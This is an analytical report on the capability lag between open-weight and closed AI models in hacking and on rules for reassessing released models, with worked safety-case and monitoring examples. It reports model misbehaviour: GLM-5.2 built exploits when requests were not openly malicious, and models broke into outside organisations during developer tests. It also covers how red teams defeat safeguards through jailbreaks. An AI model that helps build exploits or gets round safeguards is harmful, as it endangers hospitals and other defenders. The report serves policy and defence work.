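| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing public software | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| SMT 2025: school mathematics competition | 97.8% | 98.7% | 95.0% |

Measurements of how far a model lags in capability do not cover its safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that were not openly malicious in wording. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports on another evaluation, in which GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the best closed models on capability but far behind on safety.

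### Why Epoch AI's figure is higher

On 16 October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis by Barry and Jaeho Lee, put the lag at 6 to 7 months. Compared with AISI's estimate, this might suggest that open-weight models had fallen further behind, even though Z.ai had released the much stronger GLM-5.3 in the meantime.

Much of the difference seems to come from the date at which the count ends. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index. GPT-5.4, from March, scores 157, and two closed models from April score higher than GLM-5.3: GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). Epoch AI published its estimate in October, six to seven months after those three models came out. But Z.ai had released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so counting from release to release, as AISI does, gives a lag of 4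 to 5 months.

The count from release to release measures how long only closed models had a capability. Counting up to the present instead gives the age of the best downloadable model's capability, which rises every day until someone releases a better downloadable model. By early December, this count would have been about eight months for GLM-5.3, although the model had not changed.

The two estimates also use different tests, but they are not fully independent, because Epoch AI took some of the scores in its index from charts AISI published. Mantell and Stewart warn that some models' scores depend on only a few tests.

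*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports a similar lag using a different method. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. By this measure, GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, was 5.7 months behind. According to *Import AI 452*, the researchers used seven existing benchmarks and 291 new tasks, and ten security professionals helped estimate how long the tasks take people.

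### Test conditions that change the lag

All of these estimates depend on benchmarks that can still distinguish between the strongest models. On the mathematics competition in CAISI's table, GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview both scored close to the maximum, with GLM-5.2 ahead, so a lag calculated from that test alone would be zero or negative. Epoch AI suspects that the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym also no longer separates the top models, which may be why GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 there but not on ExploitBench.

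Replacing old benchmarks makes it harder to compare lags over time, because a change in the measured lag between 2025 and 2026 can come partly from the change of tests. However, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that measuring all past models on one set of tests is a mistake because "every benchmark is a product of a particular era."

Public benchmarks may also overstate the ability of models that saw the answers in training. Z.ai said GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI wrote. GLM-5.2 was about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software benchmark but 36 points behind on PortBench. PortBench's greater difficulty may explain some of this difference, but the public score alone would have made the lag look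 shorter.

The amount of effort that goes into a test matters too. AISI did not adjust its set-up to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It did check that a budget of 50 million tokens per task, on all 96 tasks, led to the same matches between open and closed models. Larger budgets can change the scores themselves a great deal. In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks of 3.1 hours half the time. When the researchers reran its failures with 10 million tokens, this rose to 10.5 hours. At the study's recent rate of progress, a doubling every 5.7 months, the increase equals about ten months of progress:

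5.7 × log₂(10.5 / 3.1) ≈ 10

If evaluators gave one model this larger budget and its rival the smaller one, the error could exceed the whole lag.

### A constant lag and a growing gap

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that the best models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. If open-weight models improve at the same rate, the best closed models can complete tasks longer by a factor of

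2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

With a lag of 4 to 7 months, this factor is 1.8 to 2.8. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, the factor would be 2.5 to 5. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded AISI's earlier trend, though AISI was unsure whether a faster trend had begun.

A developer deciding whether a release adds to what is available needs to know the gap in capability between open and closed models. A hospital defending old equipment has more reason to care about what open-weight models can do in absolute terms. If the lag is constant, these models are improving about as fast as closed ones.

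### Other domains

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average overall lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026 on a general index that combines many kinds of task. This overall lag grew slightly while AISI's cyber lag shrank. According to Epoch AI, the four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Quantifies the Open vs. Closed AI Gap* gives a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points for that gap. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, open-weight models were about seven months behind.

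The sources also differ on whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest a shorter lag in hacking than overall. Epoch AI's published figures suggest a longer one, but most of that difference disappears if the hacking lag is measured only up to GLM-5.3's release.

There seems to be no comparable public series for biology. AISI limits its conclusions to cyber capabilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and the model answered fewer of them than other Chinese models but many more than the American ones. CAISI recorded whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so the result reflects the model's safeguards rather than its ability.

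OpenAI's study of gpt-oss gives a rough estimate of the lag. The retrained model did about as well as o3 on the biology tests run with SecureBio. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and gpt-oss in August, so the lag was less than four months. But this is one comparison between models from the same company, both now more than a year old, and few outsiders could have repeated the retraining.

### The measurements as warnings

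AISI wrote in July that its result was "not predictive" of whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights about six weeks later.

AISI had good reason to be cautious, because plausible assumptions led to very different dates. The table shows the dates that result from adding several possible lags to 7 April, when Mythos Preview was announced. The third row also includes the seven months by which Epoch AI estimated Mythos Preview was ahead of the older trend, on the assumption that open-weight models would not repeat that jump.

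| Basis for the forecast | When an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| AISI's 2026 lag of 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| AISI's 2025 lag of 6 to 10 months | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| AISI's 2026 lag, without a repeat of the jump | March to June 2027 |
| Anthropic's forecast in May | Late November 2026 to late May 2027 |

Only the forecast in the top row includes the end of August. It was also the simplest, and anyone could have made it from AISI's figures. But one success is little evidence for a method, especially when the forecast covered a range of three months. GLM-5.3 scores 5 points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, so arguably it had not quite matched that model.

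The independent tests of GLM-5.3 came after people could download the model, when nobody could recall its weights. CAISI's assessment, which put the model about four months behind the leading American systems, appeared on 17 September, about three weeks after the release, as Fasano and colleagues note. Three weeks is quick for careful testing. Epoch AI's lag estimate followed after about seven weeks, and the assessment by Japan's AI Safety Institute followed after nine, as 日本時事新聞 reported. CAISI had worked at a similar pace in the summer, when its parent agency, NIST (2026), published the assessment of GLM-5.2 a month after that model's release.

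Z.ai had given an earlier warning in its August announcement. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview in July. The test set-ups may have differed, but anyone who knew both scores could have seen two weeks before the release that the models were probably close.

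### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights were due

Outside testers reported earlier on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The company launched it on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* appeared on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in the same assessment. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, on any of the 41 vulnerabilities. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20. In a 32-step attack on a simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, six steps further than GLM-5.2, and completed the attack in one of ten runs.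 The best closed models completed it in six or seven.

This assessment was early partly because it was narrow. The way Moonshot AI hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. The assessment still showed that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

The result was soon out of date as a guide to what open-weight models could do. About five weeks later, GLM-5.3 became available to download, and it could produce the complete exploits that Kimi K3 could not. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the two models effectively tie on a general index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, so that index would not have revealed the difference.

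### Models that nobody outside can test

An estimate of the lag based on released models cannot account for a model still in training. The data for AISI's July estimate ended with GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 was announced less than a month after the estimate was published. The developer may be the only one who knows that a model in training is much better than the last.

Closed models also exist internally before their release, as an early version of Mythos Preview did. Counting from the public announcement therefore understates how long a developer has had a capability. It can also overstate how long defenders have had to prepare, because defenders outside Project Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview during that time.

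In late June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. The warning came about three weeks before AISI's estimate of the lag and two months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took it to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep powerful hacking capabilities from malicious users.

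## Rules that require a risk assessment to be reopened

By autumn 2026, developers could read public estimates of what downloadable models could do. The rules they followed determined whether they then had to reassess models they had already released. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53, and the framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai each give reasons for reassessing a model.

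| Rules | Changes to the model | Changes in use | Changes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Further training, new tools, more computing per task | New uses, or integration into new products | Incidents with similar models, better test methods, any condition the developer listed in advance |
| SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model | Extensive use inside the company | None, unless the developer adds its own |
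| Concordia AI and Z.ai | Training data, post-training, architecture, tool use | Release mode | No re-testing trigger, but a periodic review of capability trends |

### When the EU Code requires an update

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply. Providers that don't follow it must show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

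The Code's Safety and Security chapter is the work of independent experts. In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) require each signatory to write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The chapter gives five examples of such grounds:

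- one of the listed conditions has come about
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or "affordances" have changed, for instance through post-training, new tools or more computing per task
- people use the model differently or have built it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one
- new developments suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate, for instance because the tests no longer reflect real conditions

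The second and third examples would have covered OpenClaw, which gave existing models access to people's email and files. A fall in prices could also count if it led users to use much more computing on each task.

The Code is less clear about a rival's release. A developer that had listed "no downloadable model builds exploits as well as ours" as a condition might have had to update its report when GLM-5.3 was released. A developer that had not listed it could argue that its own model was no more dangerous than before. The first example therefore depends on which conditions the developer lists, and the developer has little incentive to list many.

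### The Code's deadlines

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Deliberate change to the model that requires an update | Before the changed model goes on the market |
| Other grounds for an update | A "reasonable amount of time" after the signatory learns of them |
| Routine update for a signatory's most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| Sending a confirmed update to the AI Office | Five business days |
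| First report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure | Two days after learning of the model's involvement |
| First report of a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days after learning of the model's involvement |

An update requires a full new risk assessment, although the signatory can reuse any parts that still hold. The deadlines are strictest for events the signatory causes or is almost certain to notice. For a gradual change outside the company, such as falling prices, the only deadline is a "reasonable" time.

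The six-month update could fill this gap, but a signatory may skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report. A model that has stayed the same while its surroundings changed may therefore be exempt from the routine check. The signatory still has a duty to update after a material change, but someone at the company first has to notice the change.

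Six months between routine updates is also long compared with the lag of open models behind closed ones, which AISI put at 4 to 7 months for hacking. If a report on Claude Mythos Preview had been published when the model was announced on 7 April, its next routine update would have been due in early October, more than five weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

Signatories must also review their general safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it inadequate. In that review, they consider how their models are likely to be used over the next year.

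### What signatories have to watch

After release, signatories must monitor the model's capabilities, tendencies, affordances and effects. The chapter suggests collecting user feedback, offering rewards for finding flaws, and searching software repositories, known malware and public forums. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already found safe.

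Most of this monitoring concerns the signatory's own model. The chapter covers the rest of the ecosystem in its rules on risk analysis, which suggest studying what other models on the market can do and forecasting trends in computing and training efficiency. An appendix in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, adds the balance between attack and defence, including the number, capacity and motivation of possible attackers. The appendix therefore covers most of the external drivers in the Firefox and GLM-5.3 cases.

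However, signatories have to do this wider analysis only as part of a full assessment, before release and again when something triggers an update. A careful developer would watch the market continuously anyway, but one that did only what the more specific monitoring duties require could miss the change that should have triggered a new assessment.

Two provisions of the Code depend on changes in other models. Under the first, a signatory can skip some requirements by showing that its model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". If the reference model loses that status, the signatory has six months to find another or meet the requirements in full. Under the second, a signatory no longer has to protect a model against theft once someone publishes the weights of a more capable one.

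### The Commission's powers and their first use

The European Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission's AI Office may demand information, test a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can also evaluate a model after the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, alerts it to a systemic risk. The Commission says it prefers to start with informal technical discussions with developers.

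The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

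In October the Commission confirmed that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into outside organisations. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By 6 December it was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January.

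These incidents happened during the companies' own tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to them. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The Commission's decisions in the two cases will not settle when a developer must reassess a released model because of a change elsewhere.

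### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If a developer makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. It must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the day it deploys the model.

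Huxiu notes that further training counts towards the law's compute threshold, so it can bring a model under the law. But the main disclosure duties apply at deployment. A developer does not have to publish a new report on an unmodified model just because a rival releases a model, someone else builds a new agent harness or prices fall.

Developers can go further than the law requires. Their frameworks must describe any criteria that trigger an update and how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). If a developer promised to reassess its models whenever an open-weight model came close to them, California could try to enforce that promise. A developer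 that made no such promise would not face this risk, so the law gives cautious companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

SB 53 also limits which harms count as a catastrophic risk. It leaves out harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model "materially contributed" to it. In experiments by Jones and colleagues on attacks that combine two models, the more capable model added so much to some attacks that its contribution looks material. But a developer could reply that its model only did ordinary programming, and the law does not define how large or how direct a contribution has to be.

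Another exclusion in SB 53 covers information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot use it simply because a rival's chatbot gives the same answers. Unlike the Code's rule on theft, this exclusion does not loosen as competitors release more capable models.

### Re-testing under the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues want developers to re-test the affected parts of a system, rather than rely on the old assessment, after a material change in training data, post-training methods, architecture, tool use and agent capabilities, or release mode. They call such changes "delta evaluation triggers". The post-training that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 would clearly have required new tests under this proposal.

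The developer makes most of the listed changes. The list omits rivals' releases, cheaper computing, derivatives made by others, growth in the number of users, and weaker or slower defences. It is unclear whether a harness like OpenClaw, which outsiders connect to a model after release, counts as a change in agent capabilities.

These omissions are surprising, because the framework's own thresholds depend on much more than capability. Four of the five triggers concern the model or its tools. The fifth, release mode, affects the environment and the range of possible attackers. None concerns resilience, so if hospitals fell behind on security updates, a model could cross the framework's threshold without triggering new tests.

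The framework partly makes up for this by recommending that developers periodically review whether cumulative capability trends have shifted the appropriate threshold for release. The review is meant to catch risk that builds up over several releases, but it has no fixed interval and mainly helps with decisions about the next model. Tse and colleagues also suggest monitoring models already in circulation indirectly, such as by tracking public derivatives and watching for misuse of comparable closed models. They acknowledge that these methods do not restore the developer's view of what people do with downloaded copies.

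### What companies had promised by December 2025

SB 53 relies on companies' own frameworks, so their contents matter. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, supporting quotations and suggestions for each company on each criterion.

Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because they concentrated on fixed categories such as cyberattacks and weapons. The median was 21% for risk treatment, the group of criteria that included continuous monitoring.

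According to the study, developers may need new safeguards even if a model's capabilities stay constant, because threats can change, for example through better agent harnesses or new methods of attack. This makes the low scores on unknown risks more worrying than the overall median, since a developer that looks only for risks on its list is likely to miss an unfamiliar one.

The scores measure written commitments, so a company that monitors its models well but promises little would score poorly. They also depend on the researchers' judgement and on a demanding standard. A score of 18% doesn't mean a company manages 18% of its risks.

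Later policy changes strengthened some rules and weakened others. Anthropic's periodic risk reports give it a regular chance to consider outside changes, but its February 2026 policy rewrite also dropped some earlier promises. The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework added explicit triggers for re-testing, but they don't cover most outside changes.

### Who should watch the ecosystem

Developers can reasonably object that they are not responsible for everything that happens around their models. Anthropic cannot make Mozilla ship updates faster or see who runs GLM-5.3, and its rivals keep their unreleased models secret. If a developer were liable for every harm that other companies' choices made possible, its liability would depend very little on its own conduct.

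This objection is much weaker against a duty to reassess, which only requires the developer to check whether its statement about its own model is still true. The duty does not make the developer responsible for a rival's release. The developer is in the best position to check, because it knows which assumptions it made and, for a closed model, how customers use it.

Watching the ecosystem is a different task, and it is wasteful for every company to do it separately. The experts who led the drafting of the Code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under its systemic-risk rules. If each tested the latest model of every other, they would need 20 to 210 sets of tests:

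n × (n − 1) = 5 × 4 = 20, or 15 × 14 = 210

One public body could do the same work with 5 to 15. It could also test models from companies that had not signed anything. It would have no commercial interest in the result, whereas a company that monitors its rivals may notice changes that justify loosening its safeguards sooner than ones that justify tightening them.

Governments already do some of this, as the tests by AISI and CAISI show. Under the Code, signatories must take into account relevant information, including such findings, from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel and other bodies that the AI Office endorses for this purpose. If the AI Office had formally told signatories in September that GLM-5.3 built exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, they would have struggled to claim they had no grounds to reconsider.

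Limited capacity weakens public monitoring. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the experts who had led its drafting warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to scan the frontier of AI development. In their statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code, they asked for a dedicated foresight unit and for 100 staff in the AI safety unit. The Commission has since opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These channels help uncover violations, but a fall in prices or a new open-weight model is not a violation, so nobody has a reason to report it there.

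The most workable division of labor is for public bodies to measure what affects every developer, such as the lag between open and closed models, and for each developer to say what the results mean for its own models. Governments would still need information that only companies have, such as patterns of misuse among their customers. This division would also leave unsettled who is accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose, which Tse and colleagues treat as an open question.

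### Reassessing a model that nobody can recall

Within days of a new assessment, the developer of a closed model can strengthen its filters, limit it to fewer users or withdraw it. The Commission could order a recall of an open-weight model, but the developer could only remove its own download page and stop hosting the model.

Tse and colleagues write that if a developer finds after release that an open-weight model poses an unacceptable risk, the response must shift to the ecosystem. Hosting platforms can remove derivatives built for attacks, and software makers can repair the flaws that the model exploits, as Mozilla did in Firefox 159. The developer can also use a reassessment to decide what to withhold from its next release.

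The benefit of reopening a risk assessment depends heavily on how quickly the resulting warning arrives. A warning that reaches hospitals two weeks after a release gives them time to disconnect vulnerable equipment before many attackers have learned to use the model, but one that arrives six months later may come too late to prevent attacks.

Assessment before release therefore matters more for open-weight models, and the Code does not fully reflect this. Signatories must finish their risk assessment before putting any model on the market. But if the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may submit a shorter interim report at release and the full Model Report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office could still ask for changes to a closed model after reading the full report, but by then thousands of people might have copies of an open-weight model.

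The duty to monitor also ends when a developer retires a model from the market. Retirement usually ends the use of a closed model, but people can go on using and modifying an open-weight one for years.

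## Safety cases that list and monitor outside assumptions

When a change elsewhere means a developer has to reassess its model, it first needs to know which of its assumptions the change affects. A safety case can help because it lists each assumption next to the claims that depend on it. Some researchers also want to attach a measurement to each assumption, so that the developer learns when an assumption has failed and which part of the argument to revise.

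### The parts of a safety case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a template for an inability argument, in which a developer argues that its model is too poor at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. The template consists of claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters. A claim is a statement about the world. An argument explains how narrower claims support a broader one. Evidence, such as a test result, supports the narrowest claims. A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false despite the evidence.

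The argument runs from the broadest claim, that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, down to test results in three steps:

1. **Risk models.** The developer lists ways the model could cause harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with technical skills but little knowledge of security uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer concentrates on the easiest attacks, since a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
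2. **Proxy tasks.** The developer chooses hacking puzzles that represent the skills the attack requires. It also sets the score at which the model could raise this attacker to the level of someone with one to three years of professional experience.
3. **Evaluation.** The developer runs the puzzles, shows that the model scored below the threshold, and argues that its testers got as much out of the model as the attacker could.

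Each step depends on side claims, for example that the puzzles resemble real attacks. Several parts of the template also depend on conditions outside the developer's control.

| What the template assumes | External driver that could undermine it | How the template deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker has up to $1,000 and several weeks | Falling prices | Fixes the figures in a definition |
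| Testers used tools and methods as good as the attacker's | New agent harnesses | Suggests watching leaderboards, code-sharing sites and new research, and setting cautious thresholds |
| Evaluators know how well attackers do with only an internet search | Free, capable open-weight models | Relies on experiments and expert estimates |
| Well-defended infrastructure keeps its security up to date | Slower or weaker defences | Fixes this in a definition |
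| New kinds of attack will not pose an unacceptable risk | Changes in attackers' methods | Requires monitoring, a procedure for revising the case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline |

The $1,000 budget shows how a safety argument can depend on a price that no one monitors. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 per version, so an attacker with this budget could afford to attack one version. If the price halved, the same attacker could afford to attack two without any change to the budget in the definition.

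The last row covers attacks that nobody has thought of, which developers cannot test for. Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters: harm could spread faster than the developer can notice and respond, especially through open-weight models, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Goemans and colleagues leave the solutions to whoever writes a full safety case, and note that the case for an open-weight model may need more foresight.

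The template is a proof of concept for a hypothetical system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had sketched a similar inability argument but did not claim that such a case would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

### Attaching indicators to claims

A dynamic safety case is one that people update with new evidence while the system is in use. The method comes partly from work on self-driving cars. Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, engineers attach indicators to claims in the safety case and set a threshold for each indicator. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim no longer holds. Lagging indicators, such as the number of accidents, record harm after it happens. Leading indicators, such as how often a car's software identifies objects with low confidence, give earlier warning.

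After a threshold is crossed, engineers have to revise the claim and everything that depends on it. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes labels that record which assumptions someone is monitoring and which parts of the argument a change affects. Engineers can then recheck those parts without repeating the whole analysis.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, express confidence in a claim as three numbers that add up to one:

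belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Here r is the number of observations that support the claim, and s is the number that count against it. Their example is software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. While the car drives, a monitor checks how many nearby cones the software misses. A period without violations gradually raises confidence in the claim, while a violation immediately lowers it by moving belief to disbelief. The researchers demonstrated this in a driving simulator.

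The method suits a car that produces thousands of observations an hour, but outside assumptions produce far fewer. Suppose a developer assumes that no downloadable model can build exploits as well as its own, and three new open-weight models in a row fall short. Belief is then only 3/5, or 0.6, and uncertainty is 0.4. If the fourth model matches the developer's, the assumption is false regardless of the earlier results. For assumptions like this, a plain threshold works better than a confidence score. Herd and Heinemann distinguish between indicators that produce a steady stream of data and those that change with particular events or at long intervals. Their update rule covers only the steady stream, whereas most outside assumptions about AI models change with events such as a release.

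### Risk estimates that change during deployment

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* makes continued deployment depend on a risk estimate that the developer keeps recalculating. A red team, whose members get paid to defeat the safeguards, tries to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long this takes. The developer combines the results with experts' estimates in a formula:

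R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

R is the expected harm per year, a is the number of attempts, and D is the damage per success. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers spend on an attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards reduce p(t) by using up attackers' time. If an attacker has 100 hours and needs 40 to bypass the safeguards, the chance of success is the same as after 60 hours with an unprotected model. The risk the assistant adds is R with the protected assistant minus R without any assistant.

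The red team continues after release, and it may search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them on black markets, as attackers would. If the risk estimate is heading above the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. The researchers tested whether one month was enough by simulating a new jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. It was enough in the simulation, where risk took three months to cross the threshold because each attempt takes a long time.

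They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and warn that it probably would not work for threats that develop quickly. Cyberattacks can develop much faster than the pathogen projects in their example. GLM-5.3's fastest Firefox exploit took 12 hours, so a month would be far too long.

A competitor's release can also lower this estimate while raising total harm. Suppose attackers would cause 1.0 units of harm a year without the assistant and 1.3 with it, so it adds 0.3. A competitor then releases a capable open-weight model, and the two figures rise to 1.6 and 1.7. The assistant now adds only 0.1, so the developer's estimate has fallen by two-thirds even though total harm has risen from 1.3 to 1.7. If the developer never updates the figure for a world without its assistant, the release may not affect the estimate at all. A developer that wants to know the total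 harm therefore has to monitor it separately.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a statistical model that estimates risk from a deployed system's inputs and outputs. In each repeated cycle, the statistical model predicts the system's next interaction, measures how surprising the actual one was, and estimates how much risk comes from the system's data, hardware and model. It then selects a change to one of these components and updates itself.

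Banerjee and Raju's example is an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. The assistant normally answers cautiously, so CENTRY assigns a probability of 4% to a confident answer without sources. When such an answer appears, its surprise is −ln 0.04, or about 3.2, which exceeds the alert level of 2.5. CENTRY then estimates a 97.7% probability that the data component's risk is elevated. Because this is above the 30% limit, CENTRY disables a poor source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant gives a confident answer. Banerjee and Raju chose all these numbers for illustration and have not tested CENTRY experimentally.

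They do prove limits on false alarms and delays under strong assumptions. If the alarm level is k standard deviations above the normal level, the chance of a false alarm at any one check is at most

½ × e^(−k²/2)

With daily checks, this allows up to about 25 false alarms a year if the alarm level is two standard deviations, and about two a year if it is three standard deviations. But a higher alarm level takes longer to detect a real increase in risk.

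CENTRY would probably have missed GLM-5.3's release if it had been monitoring a rival model, because it tracks only the monitored system's own interactions, and the release did not directly change those. If some attackers had switched to GLM-5.3, the rival's traffic would have looked safer. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that their model includes the deployment environment only indirectly.

### An illustrative case for a restricted model

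None of these methods comes with a ready-made list of outside assumptions for a cyber-capable model. The following safety case is an invented illustration of what one could look like. A developer has a model that builds exploits much better than any model the public can use, and it gives access only to vetted defenders. Its main claim is that this restriction keeps the risk of serious attacks acceptably low while defenders make repairs. Three narrower claims support it:

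- Vetted users do not misuse the model or let others use it.
- Outsiders cannot easily get a similar capability elsewhere.
- Defenders repair the flaws that the model finds before attackers can exploit them.

The developer can check the first claim itself. The other two depend on outside assumptions.

| Outside assumption | Indicator | Trigger | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open models:** no downloadable model builds exploits nearly as well | Best ExploitBench score of any open-weight model, including announced ones | 80% of the restricted model's score | A public testing institute | Seek early access for testing, warn defenders, give more of them access |
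| **Tools:** new harnesses do not greatly improve weaker models | Score of one older model in the best public harness | 25% more tasks solved than in the developer's own test | The developer's evaluation team | Repeat the tests with the new harness |
| **Price:** an exploit costs more than a casual attacker can pay | Lowest published computing cost of an exploit for current software | $1,000 | The developer's evaluation team | Re-estimate the number of attackers |
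| **Derivatives:** ordinary users cannot get a capable model without safeguards | Downloads of modified copies of any model above the first trigger | 1,000 downloads of one copy | The hosting platform | Test the copy, remove it if necessary, inform the developer |
| **Defences:** maintainers repair most flaws in time | Share of serious flaws repaired within 90 days of a report | Less than half | The developer, with maintainers' records | Pay for maintainers' time, report the most dangerous flaws first |

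The owner watches the indicator and announces when it has reached the trigger. For derivative models, the owner has to be the hosting platform, because the developer cannot see all the downloads.

### The same table in 2026

With Claude Mythos Preview as the restricted model, the first trigger would have worked reasonably well. CAISI measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench in July, so the trigger would have been about 46%. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 scored well below that. GLM-5.3 passed it on 14 August, when Z.ai announced a score of 54.4%.

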